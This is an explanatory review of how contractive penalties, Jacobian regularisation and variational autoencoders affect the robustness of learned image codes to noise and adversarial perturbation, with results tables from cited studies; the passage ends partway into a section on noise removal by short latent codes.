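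The experiments used MNIST and a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10. The errors and the shares of saturated units are in per cent. The Jacobian norms are in units of $10^{-4}$ for MNIST and $10^{-5}$ for CIFAR-10.

| First-stage training | MNIST error | Norm | Saturated | CIFAR-10 error | Norm | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14 | 0.73 | 86 | 47.86 | 2.40 | 86 |
| Denoising, Gaussian | 1.18 | 0.86 | 18 | 54.81 | 4.94 | 20 |
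| Boltzmann machine | 1.30 | 2.50 | 79 | – | – | – |
| Denoising, masking | 1.57 | 7.87 | 68 | 49.03 | 4.85 | 81 |
| Weight decay | 1.68 | 5.00 | 13 | 55.03 | 34.9 | 23 |
| No penalty | 1.78 | 17.5 | 50 | 55.47 | 44.9 | 23 |

The contractive autoencoder had the lowest error on both datasets. On MNIST, its Jacobian norm was 24 times smaller than the plain autoencoder's, and it misclassified 114 test digits, compared with 178 for the plain autoencoder. The Gaussian denoising autoencoder misclassified 118, a difference from 114 that is too small to show which of the two models is better.

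Rifai and colleagues concluded that the Jacobian norm correlates strongly with the final error, but the correlation is loose. On MNIST, the masking network had a larger norm than the weight-decay network (7.87 against 5.00) but a lower error. On CIFAR-10, the two denoising networks had almost the same norm (4.85 and 4.94), but their errors were nearly 6 points apart. The weight-decay network's norm was seven times that of the Gaussian denoising network, yet its error was only 0.2 points higher.

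Saturation doesn't explain the errors either. On CIFAR-10, the two networks with mostly saturated units did much better than the other three. On MNIST, the Gaussian denoising network came second with only 18% of its units saturated. Its norm was nearly as small as the contractive network's, so it must have achieved this mainly through smaller weights. Two encoders can therefore be equally flat at the training images for different reasons, and they may respond differently to larger noise.

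The experiment did not add noise to the test images, so it did not measure how well the finished classifier handles noisy digits. The error rates show that contractive training gives a classifier a good starting point, but fine-tuning then changes the encoder.

### Digits with noisy backgrounds

One of the harder tasks in the same paper did involve noise. Rifai and colleagues compared a stack of two contractive layers with the three-layer networks from the 2010 study of denoising autoencoders. The contractive stack had lower error than the denoising stack on digits over photographs (15.50% against 16.68%) and on plain digits with a small training set (2.48% against 2.84%), but higher error on rotated digits over photographs (45.23% against 43.76%).

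On digits with random-noise backgrounds, the contractive stack had an error of 10.90%, compared with 10.30% for the denoising stack and 6.73% for the stack of Boltzmann machines. A three-layer stack of ordinary autoencoders had an error of 11.28%, so contraction reduced the error at most slightly, though with one layer fewer.

A likely reason is that the training images also contained the noise. The autoencoder had to reproduce the random background, so its encoder had to stay sensitive to it. A contractive penalty can only remove variation that is rare in the training data, and here every image had a different background. The denoising stack had the same problem, because its "clean" targets also contained the background.

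### Singular values and contraction curves

The Frobenius norm does not show which directions an encoder ignores, so Rifai and colleagues also computed the singular values of each encoder's Jacobian on grey-scale CIFAR-10 images. The contractive autoencoder's Jacobian had a few large singular values followed by a steep drop, as expected of an encoder that follows a low-dimensional surface. The denoising autoencoder showed this pattern less clearly, and the plain and weight-decay autoencoders did not show it.

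A few large singular values mean that the encoder responds to only a few directions, but these need not be the directions in which real images vary. The 2012 paper tests this more directly by generating images, repeatedly adding noise to the code, decoding it, and encoding the result. The noise is either the same in all directions or shaped by the Jacobian, as $JJ^\top\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ random, so that it mostly follows the directions to which the encoder is sensitive. Shaping the noise was critical for producing good digits and faces, which suggests that the sensitive directions lead from one plausible image to another.

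The directions in which a contractive code stays sensitive include changes that a classifier should ignore. Rifai and colleagues slightly shifted, rotated, scaled or slanted MNIST digits and measured how much the most active code units changed, relative to each unit's normal variance. The score was 8.23 for one contractive layer and 2.84 for two. Training the upper layer to ignore noise along the lower layer's sensitive directions reduced it to 1.95. On a set of faces labelled by expression, the extra training also cut the classification error from 23.73% to 21.78%, although the results varied by 1 to 1.6 points between the five splits of the data. Contraction alone makes a code stable against pixel noise, but the code can still change when a digit tilts.

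The contractive autoencoder's contraction ratio rose at first with distance from the training images, and peaked at about the largest distance between two training examples. The Gaussian denoising autoencoder was the only other network whose ratio did not fall steadily. Stacking two contractive layers increased the contraction and moved the peak to a larger distance.

The rising part of the curve means that protection against noise weakens as the noise grows. *Higher Order Contractive auto-encoder* (2011), from the same group, tried to extend this protection by adding a penalty on the encoder's second derivatives to keep the Jacobian small further from the training images.

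More recent measurements show that the Jacobian predicts changes in the code accurately only for very small changes to the input. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, perturbed 1,000 photographs in random directions and compared the change in the code with the Jacobian's prediction for seven modern image encoders, none of them trained with a contractive penalty. The two differed by more than 10% at a median input change of only 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels per pixel, depending on the encoder, where a grey level is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ is about 25 grey levels.

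All seven encoders had the curve that Rifai and colleagues found in contractive autoencoders. The code moved further than predicted at small distances and less far at larger ones. So a peak in the curve alone does not indicate contractive training.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on adversarially perturbed images, which tends to produce small Jacobians. The strongest such training cut the predicted squared movement by a factor of about 1,700, but the prediction still held only up to about 0.2 grey levels. At 37 grey levels, the code moved about 26 times as far as predicted (658 times in squared distance). These networks were not trained with an explicit Jacobian penalty, but the result suggests that the Jacobian at clean images can be a misleading measure of robustness.

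### The cost in deep networks

For one sigmoid layer, the penalty has a simple formula that takes about as long to compute as the reconstruction error. Rifai and colleagues trained their deeper networks one layer at a time, so they could use this formula throughout. A deep encoder trained all at once has no such formula, and each row of its Jacobian requires a separate backward pass, which traces one output's derivatives back through the network. A code of 32 numbers needs 32 passes per image, and the 6,272-number codes that Shrivastava and colleagues studied would need 6,272.

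*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) penalises each layer's Jacobian instead of the whole encoder's. This takes little compute, but it is stricter. If a lower layer passes on a detail that the next layer discards, the whole encoder is insensitive to that detail, yet the lower layer is still penalised for passing it on. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, cite reports that layer-wise penalties reduced clean accuracy and added little robustness.

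The alternative is to estimate the full norm from random combinations of the outputs. For a random vector $v$ whose entries are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, one backward pass computes the derivative of $v\cdot f(x)$ with respect to the input, which is $v^\top J$. Its squared length equals $\|J\|_F^2$ on average, because the products of different entries of $v$ average to zero.

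For example, the Jacobian of the two-pixel blending encoder has rows $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. If the entries of $v$ have the same sign, $v^\top J$ is $\pm(1, 1)$ and the estimate is 2. If they have opposite signs, it is $\pm(0.2, -0.2)$ and the estimate is 0.08. The two estimates average to the correct value, 1.04, but neither is close to it. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) uses one random vector per training step anyway, on the grounds that the errors average out over thousands of steps.

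Hoffman and colleagues use random vectors of length 1 and multiply the result by the number of outputs. One of their printed formulas omits this factor, but their algorithm includes it. On MNIST, with 100 images per step, one random vector gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact computation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty, and at most about twice as long on the other networks they timed.

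*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) explains that the random vector belongs on the output side because the backward pass can then reuse the computation that produced the output. A random vector on the input side would need another forward pass.

A third estimator needs no derivatives. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) runs the network on the input with and without small Gaussian noise and uses the squared difference of the outputs, $\|f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)\|^2$, which for small noise averages $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. With larger noise, this quantity measures how far the code moves at that noise level and no longer estimates the Jacobian norm. It may then be more useful to penalise, because the Jacobian predicts the code's movement only for small perturbations.

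### Tests with noisy inputs

Several later studies did add noise to the test data, but they penalised classifiers, not autoencoders. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST digits. Penalising the Jacobian of its ten output scores reduced the Jacobian's norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while weight decay reduced it to 4.6. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. When they added Gaussian noise to the test digits, the network with the Jacobian penalty kept more of its accuracy than networks trained with weight decay or dropout. However, they had chosen the penalty's strength partly by how well it worked against that same kind of noise. On digits from another dataset, USPS, the penalty raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.3%, while weight decay raised it to 83.3%.

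*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) studies neural ODEs, which transform an input in many small steps, $x_{k+1} = x_k + h f(x_k)$, as if following a differential equation. Such a network is contractive if the distance between any two inputs shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\rho t}$, where $t$ is the time elapsed and $\rho$ the contraction rate. A penalty on the Jacobian of $f$ could encourage this, but the paper penalises the convolution filters instead to save computation. Its penalty pushes filters towards a strongly negative centre weight and small weights elsewhere, which guarantees contraction if the pattern is pronounced enough.

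They trained ten networks of each kind and tested them on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations across the ten networks.

| Test noise | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, penalty | Fashion-MNIST, no penalty | Fashion-MNIST, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 ± 0.3 | 98 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.2 |
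| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 65 ± 23 | 94 ± 4 | 75 ± 4 | 85 ± 1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 45 ± 21 | 79 ± 8 | 47 ± 4 | 72 ± 2 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | 37 ± 16 | 62 ± 12 | 35 ± 4 | 55 ± 4 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 10% of pixels | 76 ± 9 | 88 ± 4 | 69 ± 2 | 75 ± 2 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 30% of pixels | 42 ± 8 | 48 ± 8 | 38 ± 5 | 42 ± 5 |

The headline gain of "up to 34%" is a rise of 34 percentage points on MNIST, from 45% to 79%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The unpenalised networks varied widely on MNIST, so the steadier gains on Fashion-MNIST, 25 points at $\sigma = 0.2$, are better evidence. The benefit was smaller under salt-and-pepper noise, and when the noise affected 30% of pixels, the difference was no larger than the spread between networks.

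It is less clear that contraction caused the improvement. With $\rho = 2$ and a total time of 0.1, the definition only requires distances to shrink to $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$ of their original size, which seems too little to explain a gain of 34 points. Accuracy also hardly changed when Zakwan and colleagues varied $\rho$ from 0.1 to 15. The penalty also restricts the filter weights, and they did not compare it with ordinary weight decay, so part of the gain may come from smaller weights.

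*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) tests the closest recent relative of the contractive penalty on small classifiers with two or three hidden layers. For each layer, the DREG penalty multiplies each unit's squared slope by the sum of the unit's squared weights and adds up the results, then averages over the layers. For a single sigmoid layer, this is exactly Rifai and colleagues' formula. The study covered 960 training runs, with six regularisation methods, four activation functions, eight datasets and five random seeds.

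DREG had the highest average accuracy, 76.70%, compared with 76.27% without regularisation. On the datasets labelled "messy" in the study, the average was 75.19% for DREG and 75.30% for spectral normalisation, which limits the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix.

Only one of those "messy" datasets, a set of heartbeat recordings, has noise in its inputs, and that noise has ten times the power of the signal. On this dataset, DREG's accuracy was 0.07 points above the average of the other methods, and spectral normalisation came first with two of the four activation functions. DREG had its largest advantage on the messy version of MNIST, where the images are clean but 40% of the training labels are wrong.

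## Why do variational autoencoders resist noise, and at what cost?

A contractive autoencoder limits how far the code moves when the input changes, whereas a variational autoencoder (VAE) trains the decoder to tolerate small changes in the code. The VAE's encoder outputs a narrow distribution of possible codes for each image, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from a code drawn at random from that distribution. If noise in a new input moves the code by less than the width of the distribution, the decoder has already trained on similar codes.

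### The variational loss

For an input $x$, the encoder computes a mean $\mu_i(x)$ and a standard deviation $s_i(x)$ for each code number. During training the code is $z_i = \mu_i(x) + s_i(x)\,\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is a fresh Gaussian random number with variance 1. Downstream tasks usually take only the means. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{2\omega}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - g(z)\|^2 + \beta\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2 + s_i^2 - 1 - \ln s_i^2\big),$$

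where $\omega$ is the variance that the model assumes for the error at each pixel. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the cloud and the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every code number. It is zero only if the cloud and the prior are identical. The original VAE has $\beta = 1$, and a network with any other weight goes by the name $\beta$-VAE.

A code number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 contributes 2.31 to the KL divergence. Raising its standard deviation to 0.5 cuts this to 0.82. The penalty is therefore lower for wide distributions near the origin, while the reconstruction error is lower for narrow distributions that don't overlap.

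Multiplying the whole loss by $\omega$ does not change which network is best, so only the product $\kappa = \beta\omega$ matters. Two studies that both use $\beta = 1$ can therefore regularise with very different strengths if their values of $\omega$ differ.

The penalty also largely fixes the code's otherwise arbitrary scale. Shrinking the means tenfold would make them hard to distinguish from the sampling noise, and shrinking the standard deviations tenfold as well would raise the penalty by about 1.8 per code number if $\mu_i^2 + s_i^2$ averages 1.

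### What the penalty does in a linear network

Take one direction of the data with mean 0 and variance $v$. Let the encoder multiply it by $w_1$ to get the mean of a code number, and let the decoder multiply the sampled code by $w_2$. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives, for $v > \kappa$,

$$w_1 = \frac{\sqrt{v-\kappa}}{v}, \qquad w_2 = \sqrt{v-\kappa}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\kappa}{v}.$$

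The whole network multiplies the direction by $w_2w_1 = 1 - \kappa/v$. If $v$ is below $\kappa$, both weights go to zero and $s$ goes to 1. Weight decay with a penalty of $\kappa$ produces the same shrinkage.

In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.01, a VAE with $\kappa = 0.25$ keeps 94% of the first direction and drops the second. With noisy inputs ($\sigma = 0.5$) and the mean code, its error is 0.245. The best possible denoiser has the same error to three decimals, although the VAE was never trained on noisy inputs. The close match is partly luck, because $\kappa = \sigma^2$ here. Even at this $\kappa$, the VAE would drop a direction with $v = 0.25$, while the best denoiser would keep half of it.

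With a weak penalty of $\kappa = 0.001$, the network keeps 90% of the low-variance direction, and the encoder multiplies that direction by about 9.5. The prior pushes each latent variable in use towards a total variance of 1, so the encoder amplifies small variations to reach it, along with any input noise in the same directions. Variational training alone therefore does not guarantee a stable code. In the linear case, the strength of the penalty determines which directions the network keeps, and therefore how sensitive the encoder is.

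### Sampling smooths the decoder

Sampling adds noise to the code. Poole and colleagues showed that, for a linear decoder, this noise amounts to a penalty on the decoder's weights. For a nonlinear decoder, when the noise is small, the penalty is roughly $\sum_i s_i^2\,\|\partial g/\partial z_i\|^2$, where $g$ is the decoder and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise in $z_i$.

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) give an argument that also covers larger clouds in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*. If the decoder rebuilds an image to within a distance $E$ from every code likely to be drawn for that image, the outputs for any two such codes are at most $2E$ apart. In a code of 32 numbers with $s = 0.5$, two random draws are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 32} \times 0.5 = 4$ apart, so with $E = 2$ the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between them.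 With $s = 0.05$, the draws would be only 0.4 apart, and the same error would allow a change of 10 per unit.

The $-\ln s_i^2$ term in the penalty keeps each image's cloud of codes from shrinking to a point, and the $\mu_i^2$ term keeps the clouds from drifting apart. The clouds of all the training images roughly cover the region where codes drawn from the prior fall, so the decoder becomes smooth across that region.

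This smoothness reduces detail. Where the clouds of two images overlap, the decoder receives the same code for both, and its best output under squared error is a weighted average of the two. The model preserves a fine difference between two images only if doing so reduces reconstruction error by more than the extra penalty for keeping their clouds apart.

### The encoder between training images

None of this makes the encoder smooth. The loss is a sum over training images, so it depends on the encoder's output only at those images. Cemgil and colleagues showed the effect of this with a VAE small enough to write out as tables, in which inputs and codes each take a limited number of values. If an input value never occurs in the training data, the encoder's entry for it doesn't affect the loss and keeps its random starting value. After training, the decoder gave similar outputs for neighbouring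 codes, but the encoder could give quite different codes for neighbouring inputs.

Modelling the encoder as a table exaggerates the problem, because a neural network uses the same weights for all inputs. Training at one image therefore also changes the encoder nearby, and in a linear network it fixes the encoder everywhere. But Cemgil and colleagues found the same weakness in real networks. They trained VAEs on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, froze the encoder, and trained linear classifiers on the mean codes to detect 17 attributes such as glasses or a moustache. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 71.4% to 97.8%. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, accuracy fell to 0.0% on all 17 attributes.

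The decoded images suggest that the encoder was at fault. In one attack on the baldness classifier, the change to the photograph had no visible structure, yet the result decoded to a clearly different person with the feature the attacker wanted. A smooth decoder turned a badly misplaced code into a plausible face. These are worst-case changes, though, and an encoder that fails against them may still do well under random noise.

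### Training the encoder on its own reconstructions

Cemgil and colleagues' first remedy, the smooth encoder, searches around each training image for the small change that moves its code most, then penalises the distance between the codes of the original and changed images. Their second remedy, presented in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020), avoids this search. It starts from the observation that a VAE often fails to recover the code of an image it generated itself. Repeatedly encoding and decoding a coloured digit gradually turns it into something else.

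Their autoencoding VAE (AVAE) adds a step to training. It encodes an image to $z$, decodes $z$ to a new image $\tilde{x}$, encodes $\tilde{x}$ to $z'$, and penalises

$$\frac{\|z' - \rho z\|^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

At the coupling strength used in the main experiments, $\rho = 0.975$, the weight on the squared distance is about 10. A further term stops the cloud for $\tilde{x}$ from shrinking to a point. The decoder's weights are held constant in the added terms, so the decoder does not train on the generated images, but the encoder now trains at many points outside the dataset.

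The test used coloured MNIST digits, codes of 64 numbers, and a linear classifier trained on clean codes. The table gives digit accuracy in per cent when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between generated and real images, where lower is better.

| Training | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | Training time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
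| VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1× | 12.44 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4× | 13.01 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4× | 11.72 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5× | 15.46 |
| VAE, then AVAE step on generated images only | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 1.5× | 12.44 |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that most of the fragility was in the encoder. In that experiment, keeping the ordinary VAE's decoder and retraining only the encoder raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 5.8% to 72.8%.

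The AVAE's gain came with a higher FID and a slightly higher reconstruction error, 1371.9 against 1369.2. Cemgil and colleagues suggest that the extra constraints on the encoder may be responsible, though the smooth encoder trained at 0.2 had a better FID than the plain VAE. On CelebA, the AVAE kept 91.5% accuracy under attack for moustaches but only 3.6% for smiling. Few of the faces have moustaches, so a classifier can predict "no" by a wide margin for most of them, which probably makes it harder to attack.

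None of these results guarantees robustness. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) points out that defences for other kinds of model had appeared effective in experiments but then failed against stronger attacks.

### A margin for the reconstruction

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, derived a margin within which a VAE's reconstruction should stay close to the original one. Because a VAE's output is random, they define robustness by probability. A model $f$ is $r$-robust to a change $\delta$ in its input $x$ if

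$$P\big(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le r\big) > P\big(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| > r\big),$$

that is, if the output is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$. A smaller $r$ is a stricter requirement. For a VAE, they measure the distance from $g(\mu(x))$, the reconstruction from the mean code of the original input. The margin $R^r(x)$ is the size below which every change to the input satisfies the condition.

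The comparison is with the original reconstruction, not the clean image, so a decoder that ignored its code and always produced the same grey image would be $r$-robust for every positive $r$.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the margin:

$$R^r(x) \ge \frac{\big(\min_i s_i(x)\big)\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J(x)\|_F}$$

up to terms that vanish for small changes. Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the mean code, $p$ is the probability that the output stays within $r$ when the input is unchanged, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

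The proof starts from the worst decoder compatible with $p$, in which a flat boundary separates good codes from bad ones, at right angles to the direction in which the cloud is narrowest. Since a share $p$ of the cloud lies on the good side, the boundary is $\min_i s_i \times \Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre, and the cloud can move that far before half of it is on the bad side. A change of length $\|\delta\|$ in the input moves the mean code by at most about $\|J\|_F\|\delta\|$, so dividing the boundary's distance from the centre by $\|J\|_F$ gives the bound.

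Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smallest standard deviation is 0.5, $p = 0.9$, and $\|J\|_F = 0.4$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, the margin is at least $0.5 \times 1.28 / 0.4 = 1.6$, which is about the length of Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.057$ over 784 pixels. Doubling the standard deviation to 1 would double this bound if $p$ stayed the same. But a larger standard deviation also scatters the reconstructions more, and if that lowered $p$ to 0.7, the bound would drop to 1.3. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero.

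The bound holds for the worst direction, so it is very conservative for random noise. To first order, Gaussian noise moves the code by $\sigma\|J\|_F$, whereas the bound allows for 28 times as much, $\sigma\sqrt{784}\,\|J\|_F$. The theorem also assumes that changing the input affects only the means of the code, not its standard deviations. Camuto and colleagues tested this assumption by attacking 25 images per network and found that most of the damage came through the means.

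### Wider clouds and larger β

To test the bound, Camuto and colleagues estimated the true margin by attacking five MNIST networks at 25 inputs each. The estimate rose almost linearly with the bound, and attacks tended to do less damage where the margin was larger.

They then changed the width of the clouds directly by adding a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviations during training on MNIST. The margin at $r = 4$ grew with the constant. They also added Gaussian noise to the test digits and measured how probable the original digit was under the decoder, given the noisy digit's code. This probability stayed higher in the networks with larger constants, as it did when an attacker chose the disturbance. Because they changed only the constant, this is good evidence that noise on the code during training makes the reconstruction more robust to noise on the input.

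The bound suggests shrinking the Jacobian too, but Camuto and colleagues found that penalising its norm directly made the VAE worse at generating images. Because this made the models hard to compare, they left the penalty out of their experiments, and they give no figures for the decline.

Raising $\beta$ widens the clouds without an added constant. Camuto and colleagues prove that the ideal cloud for an image is proportional to $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)^{1/\beta}$, where $p(z)$ is the prior and $p(x\mid z)$ is the probability of the image given the code. With $\beta = 10$, the image's evidence about its code gets a tenth of the weight it has at $\beta = 1$, so the cloud stays closer to the prior. In experiments with $\beta$ at 0.1, 1 and 10, larger values gave larger margins across MNIST and better reconstructions under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ also visibly affected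 the networks with larger $\beta$ less.

It is less clear how the Jacobian changed. According to the main text, its norm fell as $\beta$ rose, but according to the appendix captions for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it increased. The linear case supports the main text, since $w_1 = \sqrt{v-\kappa}/v$ shrinks as $\kappa$ grows. The theoretical argument is weak, however. It approximates the penalty on the means as $\frac{\beta}{2}\|J(x)\,x\|^2$, which limits how strongly the encoder responds along the image $x$ itself but does little to limit its response in other directions, where most random noise lies.

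If $\beta$ is too large, it ruins the reconstructions. The samples from one image's cloud then decode to such different pictures that fewer than half fall within $r$ of the central one, so the network is not $r$-robust even when the input is unchanged.

### Noise and detail in microscope images

Carrara, Seifi and colleagues (2026), in *λSplit*, measured the drawbacks of a large $\beta$ at several noise levels. Their network separates the light of several fluorescent dyes in a microscope image. A VAE with four levels of codes turns the image into one map per dye, and a fixed formula for how the dyes' colours mix turns the maps back into an image. The loss compares that image with the input. Since the input is noisy and there is no clean target, reproducing the noise lowers the reconstruction error, so any denoising has to come from the limits on the network and its codes.

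Carrara and colleagues trained the network with $\beta$ at 0.1, 1, 2 and 5 on BioSR, a set of high-quality microscope images to which they added simulated noise. Shorter exposures collect less light and are noisier. With $\beta = 0.1$, the network kept fine detail at long exposures but fitted the noise at short ones. With larger values, it removed more noise at short exposures but lost detail at long ones. Noise and fine structure both change quickly from pixel to pixel, and the penalty suppresses both. Similarly, networks with more code levels did better on clean images, while those with fewer did better on noisy ones. They chose $\beta = 1$ and four levels as a compromise. Their loss averages the squared error over pixels and the KL divergence over code entries, so their $\beta = 1$ is not comparable with $\beta = 1$ in Camuto and colleagues' experiments.

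Even the compromise setting lost accuracy on clean images. The table compares its PSNR, in decibels against the noise-free dye maps, with that of the best method that treats each pixel separately.

| Exposure | λSplit | Best pixel-by-pixel method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 38.55 | 30.56 |
| 20 ms | 44.83 | 34.64 |
| 100 ms | 46.15 | 43.00 |
| 300 ms | 46.03 | 46.77 |

The pixel-by-pixel methods kept improving as the light increased, while λSplit levelled off at about 46 dB. On the two other datasets, a pixel-by-pixel method also had the highest PSNR at the longest exposure. λSplit's large advantage at short exposures is not all due to the variational penalty, because λSplit also uses neighbouring pixels and averages 50 sampled outputs. Only the comparison between values of $\beta$ isolates the penalty. On another dataset, some noise remained in the output at the shortest exposure of 2 ms,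 and Carrara and colleagues recommend adding a component made specifically for denoising.

### Posterior collapse

If the penalty completely outweighs the reconstruction error, the encoder maps every image to the same distribution over codes, the prior. The code then contains no information about the image, and the decoder's output does not depend on the code. This is called posterior collapse, since "posterior" is the Bayesian name for the encoder's distribution. Individual code numbers can also collapse while the rest stay useful. In the linear example, the direction with variance 0.01 collapsed once $\kappa$ exceeded 0.01.

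A collapsed latent dimension does not change when noise is added to the input, so collapse can look like robustness. A linear VAE removes noise by collapsing dimensions, which, like the contractive penalty, can discard useful low-variance features. Partial collapse might explain some of the stability that Shrivastava and colleagues observed in variational codes as noise increased, though they did not test for it.

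Aliahmadi, Babayan and van Anders (2026), in *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization*, review two common explanations for posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the code: the pull of the KL penalty, and a decoder flexible enough to model the data without the code. The usual remedies follow from these explanations and include a penalty weight below 1, a weight that rises gradually during training, a different prior, or a weaker decoder. A lower weight reduces some of the protection against noise because it narrows the distribution of codes the encoder assigns to each input.

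Aliahmadi and colleagues drop the KL penalty. They sample a family of encoders that reconstruct well with the current decoder, and train the decoder on the codes from all of them. As in a VAE, the decoder trains on scattered codes, but the scatter comes from differences between these encoders rather than from a fixed prior. On MNIST, their codes formed several separate clusters, whereas a VAE's codes often collapse into one.

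### Adding noise to the input as well

A plain VAE trains on clean inputs, so its encoder never sees noisy ones during training. *Denoising Criterion for Variational Auto-Encoding Framework* (Im, Ahn et al., 2015) combines the VAE with denoising training. The denoising VAE corrupts the input $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, samples the code from the encoder's distribution for $\tilde{x}$, and compares the output with the clean $x$. The KL penalty applies to that same distribution. The corrupted copies cover some of the space around the training images, which partly answers the criticism that the loss does not constrain the encoder away from those images.

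In the linear case, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ during training, the network multiplies a direction by

$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2} - \frac{\kappa}{v},$$

or by zero if this is negative. The first term is the best denoiser's factor, and the penalty then shrinks the result further. Using a strong penalty on top of the noise is therefore wasteful. In the two-direction example, with $\sigma^2$ and $\kappa$ both 0.25, the error on noisy inputs rises from 0.245 for the plain VAE to 0.262. But the added noise makes a weak penalty sufficient. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the denoising VAE multiplies a direction of variance 0.25 by 0.46, close to the ideal 0.5, where the plain VAE with $\kappa = 0.25$ drops it. The training noise sets how much to shrink each direction, and $\beta$ no longer has to do that job. This only works if the training noise resembles the noise in use.

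Im and colleagues added the noise for a different reason. Averaging the encoder's Gaussians over the corruptions of one image gives a mixture, which can take shapes that a single Gaussian cannot. If each pixel of a binary image with $D$ pixels may flip, the mixture has $2^D$ components. They argued that this could give a tighter bound on the probability of the data.

Im and colleagues train with a looser bound than the full mixture would give, although they state that theirs is at least as tight. Computing the loss with the full mixture is intractable, so they use the density of the single Gaussian for each corrupted copy. On average, $\log q(z\mid\tilde{x})$ exceeds the log-density of the mixture by the mutual information between $\tilde{x}$ and $z$, which is never negative. Their loss is therefore still a valid bound, but a looser one. For a fixed decoder, it is an average of ordinary VAE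 bounds, each using one Gaussian, so it cannot be tighter than the bound from the best single Gaussian for the clean image.

Im and colleagues nevertheless report that their denoising VAE achieves a higher average log-likelihood than an ordinary VAE on MNIST and on Frey Face, a set of small pictures of one man's face. If a more flexible distribution over latent codes does not explain the gain, the most likely cause is that noise reduces overfitting, as it does in other networks. They also warn that the bound on log-likelihood becomes looser when corruption is strong enough to destroy the information in the input. Log-likelihood measures how well the model fits clean images, so these results do not show how the network handles noisy ones.

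Later variants change where the noise enters or how they constrain the code. *Bayesian Inversion Beyond the Generator's Range* (2026) describes the denoising adversarial autoencoder, which also rebuilds clean data from corrupted inputs. It replaces the KL penalty with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell codes from samples of the prior while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) corrupts the code instead of the input and requires that clean targets remain predictable from the noisy code. When the noise has equal variance in every direction of the code, the directions in which the code varies most have the highest signal-to-noise ratio, so this training encourages the network to store the important information there.

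## How much noise can a small latent code remove?

A code of ten numbers cannot record independent noise in each of an image's 784 pixels, so a short code leaves out most of the noise. It also leaves out real detail, and which effect is larger depends mainly on the noise level.

### Noise along the data manifold and across it

Gaussian noise added to an image splits into a tangential part, along the data manifold, and a normal part, perpendicular to it. If the manifold of 784-pixel digit images has 10 dimensions, the tangential part holds on average 10/784, or 1.3%, of the noise's squared length.

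Moving the noisy image to the nearest point on the manifold removes the noise normal to the manifold and leaves the tangential noise. At $\sigma = 0.3$, perfect projection would therefore raise the PSNR from 10.5 to 29.4 dB. A denoiser can do a little better only if some points on the manifold are more probable than others, because it can then shift its estimate towards the more probable ones.

### What a short code lets through

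In an autoencoder built from rectified linear units, everything passes through the $k$ numbers of the code, so within each region where the network is linear the output can vary in at most $k$ directions. Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, used this to bound what happens to pure noise $\varepsilon$ in a network with a one-layer encoder. If no region's linear map amplifies its input much, then with high probability

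$$\|r(\varepsilon)\|^2 \le 5\,\frac{k}{D}\,\ln(2n_1n_2\cdots n_L)\,\|\varepsilon\|^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of pixels and $n_1,\dots,n_L$ are the widths of the decoder's layers. The logarithm appears because the noise itself influences which region the input falls into, so the bound has to cover all regions at once.

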